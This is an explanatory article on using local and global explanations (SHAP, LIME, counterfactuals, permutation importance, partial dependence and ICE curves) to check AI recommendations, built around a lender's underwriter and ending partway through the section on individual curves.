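# Using local and global explanations to check, correct and put in context AI recommendations

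## How people decide with an AI recommendation and its explanation

In many workplaces, a person makes the decision after receiving a recommendation from an AI model, which may be a prediction, a score or a proposed action. Loan officers receive estimates of default risk, doctors receive suggested diagnoses, and some judges receive risk scores when they set bail. The recommendation often comes with an explanation of why the model produced this particular output, or of how the model behaves in general, to help the person tell good advice from bad. There are also legal reasons to keep a person in the process. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that a human expert can be held accountable for a decision in a way that an algorithm cannot, and that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes applications.

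### A lender and its underwriter

A lender, for example, might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. An underwriter, the employee who approves or refuses loans, follows advice to decline applicants whose estimated chance is above 25%, unless she sees a reason not to.

In one loan application, a model uses the applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job and payment history to estimate a 31% chance of default, so it recommends declining. An explanation beside the recommendation shows that high debt relative to income and two missed payments raised the estimate, while a long time in the same job lowered it. The underwriter then decides. If she approves the loan, the lender learns the outcome months or years later, when the borrower repays or defaults. If she declines it, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, which makes refusals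 hard to learn from.

### Kinds of explanation

The account of debts and missed payments above is a local explanation, which explains why the model gave this output for this case. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. For the lender, it might be a chart showing that estimated risk rises steeply once debt payments pass 40% of income. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, use a toy model that recommends whether to play tennis. Their local explanation for one day is that the outlook was sunny and the humidity normal, while their global explanation is a decision tree that covers every kind of weather. An underwriter reviewing one application mostly needs a local explanation, while a credit manager checking whether the model fits the lender's policy needs a global one.

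The source of the explanation also matters. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. For example, a lender's model could decline applicants whose debt payments exceed 45% of income, decline any others who missed two or more payments in the past year, and approve the rest. These rules are the global explanation, and tracing one applicant through them gives the local explanation.

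Many models are too large for that. If the lender's model combines hundreds of decision trees, the explanation has to be post-hoc, meaning computed after training. An analyst might fit one small tree to the big model's outputs and read the small tree instead. Pratesi and Guidotti note that a complex model is easier to imitate near one case than everywhere at once, and many local methods rely on this.

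A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A rule list has perfect fidelity because it is both the model and the explanation, but an explanation that imitates a separate model is not guaranteed to match it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the known limits of explanation techniques. The guidance for insurance supervisors that it summarises allows insurers either to restrict themselves to simple models or to deploy complex ones together with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, which estimate how much each variable influenced an output.

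### What the underwriter can do with an explanation

She can use the explanation to validate the recommendation, which means judging whether it is sound. Suppose the explanation attributes the recommendation mostly to the two missed payments. She opens the credit file and finds that they belong to another person with the same name, so the recommendation was based on bad data. Without the explanation, she might not have known which of several dozen fields to check.

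Correcting means changing something because of what a check found. The smallest correction is to change the decision on this one application. If the mix-up turns out to be common, the lender may add a business rule that sends every file with a possible name match to manual review, or it may repair the data and retrain the model.

Contextualising a recommendation means combining it with facts the model lacks. For example, a loan applicant may have signed a contract last week for a job that pays twice as much. The model made no mistake with the inputs it had, but the underwriter knows more. The explanation still helps because it shows which facts the estimate already includes. If the model has already lowered the estimated risk because an applicant has been in his job for twelve years, an underwriter who approves the loan for that reason is counting the same fact twice.

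The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to plan for similar uses. Its *What goes into an explanation?* covers applicants as well as staff, and lists incorrect inputs, irrelevant inputs and missing information as grounds on which a person might challenge an outcome. The ICO also asks organisations to train staff to consider the specific context when applying a system's results, and to avoid relying on those results too much or too little.

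### Four possible outcomes

In a yes-or-no loan decision, "too much" and "too little" reliance depend on whether the advice is right and whether the underwriter follows or overrules it. The advice is right if it matches what the lender would have chosen had it known whether the applicant would repay.

| | Underwriter follows | Underwriter overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
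| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision (error caught) |

Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers call avoiding both "appropriate reliance." The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

Real decisions are hard to place in this table. If the underwriter approves a loan that the model also favoured, she may have relied on the model or reached the same view without it. Some experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. People adopted the AI's advice in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases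 where it disagreed and was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this design cannot show whether people relied on the advice when it matched their first answer. The design also differs from much real work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

### Team accuracy

The table leads directly to a formula for how often the underwriter and the model together get the decision right. Three quantities are enough:

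- p, the AI's accuracy, or the share of its recommendations that are right;
- f, the share of right advice that the person follows;
- o, the share of wrong advice that the person overrules.

A decision comes out correct in two of the four cells. Right advice that the person follows makes up p·f of all decisions, and wrong advice that she overrules makes up (1 − p)·o. Team accuracy T is the sum:

T = p·f + (1 − p)·o

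Without the person, accuracy would be p. Subtracting p from both sides gives what she adds:

T − p = (1 − p)·o − p·(1 − f)

She adds accuracy only if the errors she catches, (1 − p)·o, exceed the errors she introduces by overruling good advice, p·(1 − f). *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same accounting, with each cell as a percentage of all decisions.

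Now give the lender a model that is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 applications. The model is right on 900 and wrong on 100. Compare two underwriters:

| | f = 0.95, o = 0.40 | f = 0.98, o = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 855 | 882 |
| Right advice overruled | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 80 |
| Team accuracy T | 0.895 | 0.902 |

The first underwriter catches 40 of the model's 100 errors but introduces 45 of her own, so the lender would do slightly better without her. The second catches only 20, but the team is more accurate than the model alone because she rarely overrides correct recommendations. So if a lender adds explanations to the screen and accuracy rises from 0.895 to 0.902, it cannot conclude that its staff have become better at spotting mistakes, since in this example they catch half as many.

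Schoeffer and colleagues construct a starker case with a model that is 70% accurate. In the baseline, people follow half of all advice at random and get 50% of decisions right. Two interventions each raise that to 60%. With the first, people overrule every wrong recommendation, along with many right ones, while with the second they overrule no wrong recommendations and just agree with the model more often. Accuracy alone would make the two look equally good, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues for reporting responses to correct and incorrect recommendations separately.

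In practice, f can be much lower than it is for either underwriter in the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their decisions were about 11 points less accurate than the model's advice. Between the barest and the richest of the four displays tested, f rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, o fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and team accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. These changes are close to what would happen if people just agreed with the model more often, whatever it recommended.

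The formula has two limits that matter for lending. First, it counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a lender more than others. If the lender set its 25% cut-off at the break-even point, a default must cost about three times what a good loan earns, so an underwriter could lower T and still save money by catching the expensive errors. Second, the formula holds only for yes-or-no decisions, where overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants the model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Participants adopted a correct suggestion 77.0% of the time and an incorrect one 61.0% of the time. When they rejected an incorrect suggestion, they reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

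### Synergy

A lender might hope for synergy, which means that the person with the AI does better than either does alone. If the first underwriter would get 85% of decisions right by herself, the model's help raises her accuracy to 89.5%. This is an improvement for her, but it isn't synergy, because the model alone gets 90% right.

Experiments typically find this too. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks, so the exact figures call for some caution. However, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the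 same researchers, found the same pattern across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

### Why better models are harder to improve on

Rearranging the condition for adding accuracy shows how it depends on the model:

o / (1 − f) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to overrule wrong advice than right advice. For the first underwriter it is 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, and for the second it is 0.20 / 0.02, or 10. When the model is 90% accurate, the right side is 9, so the first underwriter lowers accuracy and the second raises it. At 75% accuracy the right side is 3, and both would raise accuracy. At 95% it is 19, and the second underwriter, overruling at the same rates, lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.1%.

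Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong overrules both at the same rate, so the left side is 1. She therefore can't improve on a model that is right more than half the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit on how often a person can disagree with a model and still be more accurate than it. If the model is 90% accurate, 10 in every 100 recommendations are wrong. An underwriter who overrules 20 therefore overrules at least 10 correct ones, and at best matches the model's accuracy. To beat it, she must follow more than 80% of its recommendations. With a 70% accurate model, she must follow more than 40%.

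Both f and o probably change as the model improves, though the analysis above treats them as fixed. A better model may leave only errors that are hard to see from the inputs, which would lower o. People may also question it less because of its reputation. But an underwriter who learns of a new job or a forged payslip still has grounds to override the model, however accurate it becomes on the old inputs. She does have to be selective, because if the model is 99% accurate and she catches half of its errors, she improves on its accuracy only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about one in 200 of its correct recommendations.

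## Local explanations of a single recommendation

A local explanation can list the inputs that raised or lowered an estimate, describe a change that would reverse the recommendation, or show how similar cases turned out. These explanations answer different questions, and people draw wrong conclusions when they mistake one for another. The table lists five common methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
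|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The case, the model and a reference group of other cases | A share of the output for each input | Why does this estimate differ from the average? |
| LIME | The case, the model and a rule for generating variations of the case | A short list of weights | Which inputs move the estimate near this case? |
| Counterfactual explanation | The case, the model, the cut-off and the inputs that may change | One or more altered versions of the case | What would have to be different for the recommendation to change? |
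| Similar past cases | The case, an archive of old cases and a measure of similarity | A few old cases and their outcomes | What happened in cases like this one? |
| Image heatmap | The image and, usually, access to the model's internals | The image with some regions highlighted | Which parts of the image did the output depend on? |

### SHAP, worked by hand

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between this applicant's estimate and the average estimate.

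Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses only two inputs: the debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. The average estimate is 10%. One applicant has a high debt ratio and a missed payment, and the model estimates his risk at 34%. To divide the 24-point gap, SHAP needs to know what the model would estimate with some of the inputs hidden:

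- with neither input known, 10%;
- with only the debt ratio known, 16%;
- with only the missed payment known, 20%;
- with both known, 34%.

Hiding the payment record means running the model many times with this applicant's debt ratio and other applicants' payment records, then averaging the results.

Next, SHAP reveals the two inputs one at a time and measures how much each changes the estimate. Each change depends on which input comes first, so SHAP averages it over both orders.

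| Order | Debt ratio adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Missed payment first | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 10 | 14 |

SHAP assigns 10 points to the debt ratio and 14 to the missed payment, for a total of 24. Alone, the debt ratio raises the estimate by 6 points and the missed payment by 10, or 16 in total. The other 8 points appear only when both are present, and SHAP splits them evenly. An underwriter who sees only "10 and 14" can't tell that a third of the gap comes from the combination.

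The general formula for the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of input i;
- F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is how many there are;
- S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one;
- v(S) is the average estimate when only the inputs in S are known;
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the same after revealing i as well.

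The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is how much i adds once those inputs are known. With two inputs, both fractions are 1/2, which gives the averages in the table. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

Lundberg and Lee showed that these are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares and the model's average output add up to its output for the case being explained. An absent input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, its share doesn't fall.

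The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs, because 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses a sample of combinations to estimate the shares by regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews this and other approximations, some of which work only for one type of model. Averaging the sizes of the shares over many applicants gives a global explanation.

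### What an attribution does not say

An attribution is relative to a baseline, which so far has been the average over all applicants. If the lender instead compares this man with applicants who have the same debt ratio, the starting point is 16%. His debt ratio then gets a share of zero, and the missed payment gets all 18 remaining points. Both attributions are correct, because each explains the same 34% by comparing him with a different group. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution depends on choices like this one and that anyone reporting an attribution should state them.

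A share is also different from the effect of changing the input. Suppose the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error. It is tempting to subtract its 14 points from 34% and conclude that the man's real risk is 20%. But the 16% for his debt ratio alone is an average over people with and without missed payments. If one applicant in ten has missed a payment, then

16% = 0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 14%

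so the model's estimate for this man with a clean record is 14%. Correcting the error lowers the estimate by 20 points instead of 14. Both answers are below the lender's 25% cut-off, but in a closer case the difference could decide the loan. The underwriter should correct the field and run the model again instead of doing arithmetic with the shares.

A share also doesn't show that the input causes default. The model uses any pattern that helps it predict, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that even the sign of a share can mislead, through an effect called collider bias. Suppose a bank flags an account when the customer is in financial trouble or uses a card abroad. Among flagged customers, those who used a card abroad are less likely to default, because the trip may have triggered the flag instead of financial trouble. A model that receives both the flag and foreign card use as inputs may give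 foreign card use a negative share, though travelling doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. The analyst has to know what causes what to remove this distortion, and a lender that wants to act on causes needs the same knowledge.

### LIME

LIME describes how the model behaves around one case, without comparing the case with an average. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a method that works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. For a loan application, the software follows four steps:

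1. Generate hundreds or thousands of variations of the applicant by changing his inputs at random.
2. Run the lender's model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

The fit in the last step minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

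where z is a variation, f(z) is the lender's model's estimate for it, g(z) is the simple model's estimate, and π(z) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and the real applicant. The width σ, which the analyst chooses, determines how far "near" extends.

This choice can greatly change the explanation. Suppose estimated risk is flat up to a debt ratio of 40% and then climbs steeply, and the applicant's ratio is 38%. With a narrow width, almost all the weight falls on the flat part, and the debt ratio gets a coefficient near zero. With a wide width, the fit includes the climb, and the debt ratio may rank as the most important factor. An underwriter who sees only the first explanation would not learn that estimated risk starts to climb steeply two points above the applicant's ratio.

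Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no simple linear model will describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found that one way of weighting the samples makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses that weighting. LIME's usual weights produce different values because they give more influence to variations that resemble the applicant.

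### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

An attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, but the recommendation depended on the 25% cut-off. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have moved the estimate across the cut-off and changed the recommendation. For the man whose estimate was 34%, one counterfactual is "with no missed payment, the estimate would have been 14% and the recommendation would have been to approve". Another might describe a debt ratio just low enough to bring the estimate under 25%.

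*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or alter future decisions. Software such as DiCE searches for the smallest input changes that flip the output. The analyst has to specify which inputs may change and what counts as a small change. Otherwise, the search may return changes an applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger.

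Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application and reading the new estimate, so its fidelity is easier to verify than an attribution's. But a single counterfactual is incomplete, because several different changes may flip the same recommendation. It also describes only the current model, which the lender may have retrained by the time an applicant has spent a year paying down debt.

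Showing similar past cases is closer to how an experienced underwriter might reason. The software searches the archive for the five borrowers most like this applicant and reports, for example, that three of them defaulted. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* classes k-nearest neighbour models, which predict directly from the most similar past cases, as broadly interpretable. For such a model, the five borrowers are the reason for the estimate. If the lender's model is a large set of decision trees, however, they are only an illustration, because the trees may treat two people very differently even if the archive search rates them as similar. The archive also has no outcomes for applicants the lender refused.

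### Heatmaps

When the input is an image, a list of shares for a million pixels would be useless, so the software colours the image to make a heatmap. The simplest heatmaps colour each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the output. Grad-CAM, a method for the type of neural network common in image analysis, highlights whole regions. LIME can produce a heatmap by dividing the image into patches, greying out random sets of them, and finding which patches affect the output most.

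A heatmap shows a doctor which parts of an X-ray affected the model's output, but not what about those parts mattered. A highlighted patch over a lung could reflect a shadow, a texture or the edge of a rib. Some patterns have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which highlighting patches of the image can't explain.

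### Correlated inputs

Hiding an input is difficult when inputs are related. Suppose the lender's data includes monthly income and income tax paid. If SHAP hides the income and fills in other applicants' values, it will run the model on people who earn £1,500 a month but pay £4,000 a month in tax. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this version of SHAP (called marginal or interventional) often creates impossible combinations, which can make the shares misleading.

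The alternative, conditional SHAP, fills in only values that fit with what is already known. This creates a different problem. Imagine that the lender stores both annual and monthly income, that the model uses only the annual figure, and that a low income raises one applicant's estimate from 10% to 20%. Knowing either figure reveals the other, so the average estimate is 20% as soon as one of them is known. Each figure adds 10 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second:

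| | Annual income (used by the model) | Monthly income (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 5 | 5 |

Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to a field the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in loan data.

Correlation between inputs also makes their rankings unstable. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a lender could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first input and the other mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, switching versions of SHAP made little difference at the point where rankings became unstable.

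*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found a milder version of this in data on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar SHAP ranks across models, while the ranks of other variables varied a good deal. So a lender can probably trust the top reason more than the fourth, which matters if it has to give refused applicants several reasons.

One remedy is to give a group of related inputs a single share. In the income example, the two fields together get 10 points under both versions of SHAP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

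### Random sampling

LIME generates its variations at random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Kernel SHAP also samples when there are too many combinations to try them all, but it seems to vary less. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs. Rerunning LIME on identical data with new random numbers changed its ranking of the inputs more than recoding age into bands and keeping the random numbers the same.

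SHAP had a weakness of its own in that experiment. Recoding age changed its attributions 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, though part of this difference may come from how the two methods define attributions. Still, even a minor choice, such as storing age in years or in bands, can alter the explanation an underwriter sees.

Researchers also use "stable" in more than one sense. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, with DiCE close to a random baseline on some data. But when Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared explanations before and after small changes to the inputs, in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME was usually more stable than Kernel SHAP. They used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets with 93 inputs on average, so some of the change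 in Kernel SHAP's explanations may have been sampling noise.

A lender can easily test whether an explanation is stable by generating it ten times for the same application. If the top reasons change, each explanation needs more samples. Using the same random numbers each time would make the explanations identical but no more reliable.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which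 inputs ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, compared with seven in the defendant data. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) also used German Credit, and found that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their top ten inputs.

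For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, produced rankings with almost no correlation (0.001).

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose an applicant's debt ratio is 70%, far beyond the point where the risk curve levels off. SHAP gives the debt ratio a large share because it raises his estimated risk far above average. A method that measures the slope gives it almost nothing, because a slightly lower ratio wouldn't help him. Both are right, and which one the underwriter should use depends on what she wants to know. But this doesn't justify a method that gives different results for the same applicant from one run to the next.

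People often choose between conflicting explanations for weak reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who said they faced such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured fidelity.

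Choosing an explanation by intuition is the most worrying of these. If an underwriter keeps whichever explanation matches her own judgment, the model will seem to rely on the same factors she would, even when it doesn't. One of the main reasons to look at an explanation is to notice when the model relied on something odd, and she loses that chance.

### Tests of fidelity

Fidelity is a better basis for choosing, but it's hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. Most tests alter or remove inputs and check whether the ones ranked highest in the explanation change the output most. Two studies from June 2026 include a random ranking for comparison. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) used synthetic data, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used data on house prices and wine quality.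 The two studies use different scales, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Random ranking | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, piecewise | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| House prices | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Wine quality | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Both methods beat a random ranking in every row, though on the non-linear data SHAP's lead is within the margin of error. They do much worse on the wine data, which has 11 correlated chemical measurements. The synthetic rows also show why a score needs a comparison, since a score of 0.62 is only 0.06 higher than random numbers get.

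Pereira and colleagues ran a larger test, with 32 datasets and three types of model. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. On cases that all three models got right, Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.28 and 0.57, depending on how accurate the models were, and LIME averaged between −0.08 and 0.28. A simpler method, which replaces one input at a time with its average and records the change, scored above 0.8. Its lead is partly an artefact of the test, which works in much the same way. LIME's low scores may also reflect the narrow neighbourhood that the researchers chose.

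Pereira and colleagues also examined separately the cases that all three models got wrong, where an underwriter most needs a faithful explanation. LIME was less faithful on these cases in eight of ten accuracy bands, while Kernel SHAP's faithfulness was about the same. If this holds for a lender's model, LIME would be less reliable when the model's recommendation is wrong.

The type of model matters too. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a score for LIME's top three inputs of 0.98 on a neural network and 0.88 on a random forest. In both cases the score fell as the test removed less important inputs, as it should if the ranking is right. On XGBoost, a tree-based model, the scores for both LIME and SHAP stayed at about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 inputs or 82, so the score doesn't show whether either ranking was good.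 A lender would therefore have to test explanations on its own model and data. People can also manipulate explanations, changing them drastically while leaving the predictions almost the same.

### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby cases

Even a perfectly computed attribution may be useless for some questions. When a model has only one input, that input's Shapley share is the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models use only income to estimate risk. Each has an average estimate of 10% and gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a risk of 20%, so income gets a share of +10 points in both. But if he earned a little more, his estimated risk would fall in one model and rise in the other. The attribution is the same in both, so he can't tell from it whether a higher income would help him.

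*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers methods that have two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The first property, completeness, means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average. The second, linearity, means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

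If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any two ways a model might behave near a case, two models can behave in those ways and still get the same attribution. So someone who has only the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing when judging whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether that input affects the output at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on estimated survival. The theorem shows that the values couldn't establish this conclusion, but not that it was false.

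This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained in practice. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and used attributions to predict how changing one input would affect the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. Linear models avoid the problem because a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output.

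The researchers suggest instead changing the input and running the model again. Checking many inputs this way can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model responds to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. An underwriter with a question about one field needs far fewer. She can enter debt ratios of 30%, 35% and 40% and read off the three estimates, provided that the altered applications still make sense. If the ratio falls because the applicant earns more, she also has to raise the income on the application, or the model will be scoring an impossible applicant.

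## Global explanations of how a model behaves overall

Many global explanations summarise what happens when an analyst changes one field in thousands of applications and runs the model again. An underwriter can do the same with a single application. Other global explanations add up local explanations, imitate the model with a simpler one, or replace it with a model that people can read.

### Permutation importance

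Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one input stops being informative. Suppose the lender has 10,000 old loans with known outcomes, and the model's recommendations are wrong on 10% of them. The analyst shuffles the debt ratios, so that each applicant gets someone else's, and leaves the other inputs unchanged. If the model is now wrong on 16% of the loans, the debt ratio has an importance of 6 percentage points. If shuffling the years at the current address raises the error rate only to 10.1%, the model hardly depends on that input.

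Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the formula, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001:

VIⱼ = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the outcome of loan i, f is the model, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In the example, L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so dividing the sum by 10,000 gives the 6 points. The score doesn't show whether a high debt ratio raises or lowers the estimate. It also requires known loan outcomes, so it describes the model only on applicants the lender approved.

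Correlated inputs can make the importance score too low or too high. The score falls when near-duplicate inputs share one effect. Hooker and Mentch show that in a least-squares linear model, the importance of inputs on the same scale is proportional to the square of their coefficients. Suppose such a model predicts the lender's loss on each loan, and income from payslips has a coefficient of −1 and an importance of 1. The lender then adds income from tax returns, which nearly always matches. If the retrained model gives each field a coefficient of −0.5, each has an importance of only 0.25. Income matters as much as before, but an underwriter who reads the ranking sees two minor inputs and might not check a doubtful payslip. Shuffling both fields in the same order restores the score to about 1.

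The score can rise because shuffling, like marginal SHAP, creates impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, for which the model's predictions may be erratic. Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known equation with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. For the lender, income and loan size might look dominant partly because shuffling matches £12,000 incomes with £60,000 loans.

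One remedy is to restrict the shuffling so that it produces only plausible applicants. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes several ways to do this and reports that they identify the important inputs much better than free shuffling. Another is to remove the input and retrain, but this measures how well a new model does without the input, not how much the current model relies on it. Removing payslip income would barely reduce accuracy, because the new model could use the tax returns, even if the current model uses payslips.

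### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence curve shows the direction that permutation importance leaves out. To draw one for loan length, the analyst sets every application to one year, runs the model on all of them and averages the estimates. Repeating this for two years, three years and so on gives the curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ with input j set to v)

where N is the number of applications and v is the value being tried. No outcomes are necessary, so the analyst can include refused applicants.

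An average can mislead when an input has opposite effects on different people. A longer loan has smaller monthly payments, which helps borrowers with steady incomes, but it also leaves more time for an irregular income to fail. Suppose half of the lender's applicants belong to each group, and the model has learned this pattern:

| Applicants | Estimate for a 3-year loan | Estimate for a 6-year loan |
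|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 22% | 14% |
| Irregular income | 20% | 28% |
| Average (the partial dependence curve) | 21% | 21% |

The curve is flat, even though loan length changes every applicant's estimate by 8 points. An underwriter who trusts the curve might offer an applicant with an irregular income a six-year loan instead of a three-year one to make the payments easier. That would raise his estimate from 20% to 28%, above the lender's 25% cut-off.

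Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this by leaving out the averaging. The software draws one curve for each applicant, so half of the lines fall and half rise. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the method with a similar simulated case:

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

The last term applies only when X₃ is zero or more, so the slope of X₂ is −5 for about half the cases and +5 for the rest. In a tree-based model fitted to 1,000 simulated cases, the partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, while the individual curves formed a clear cross.

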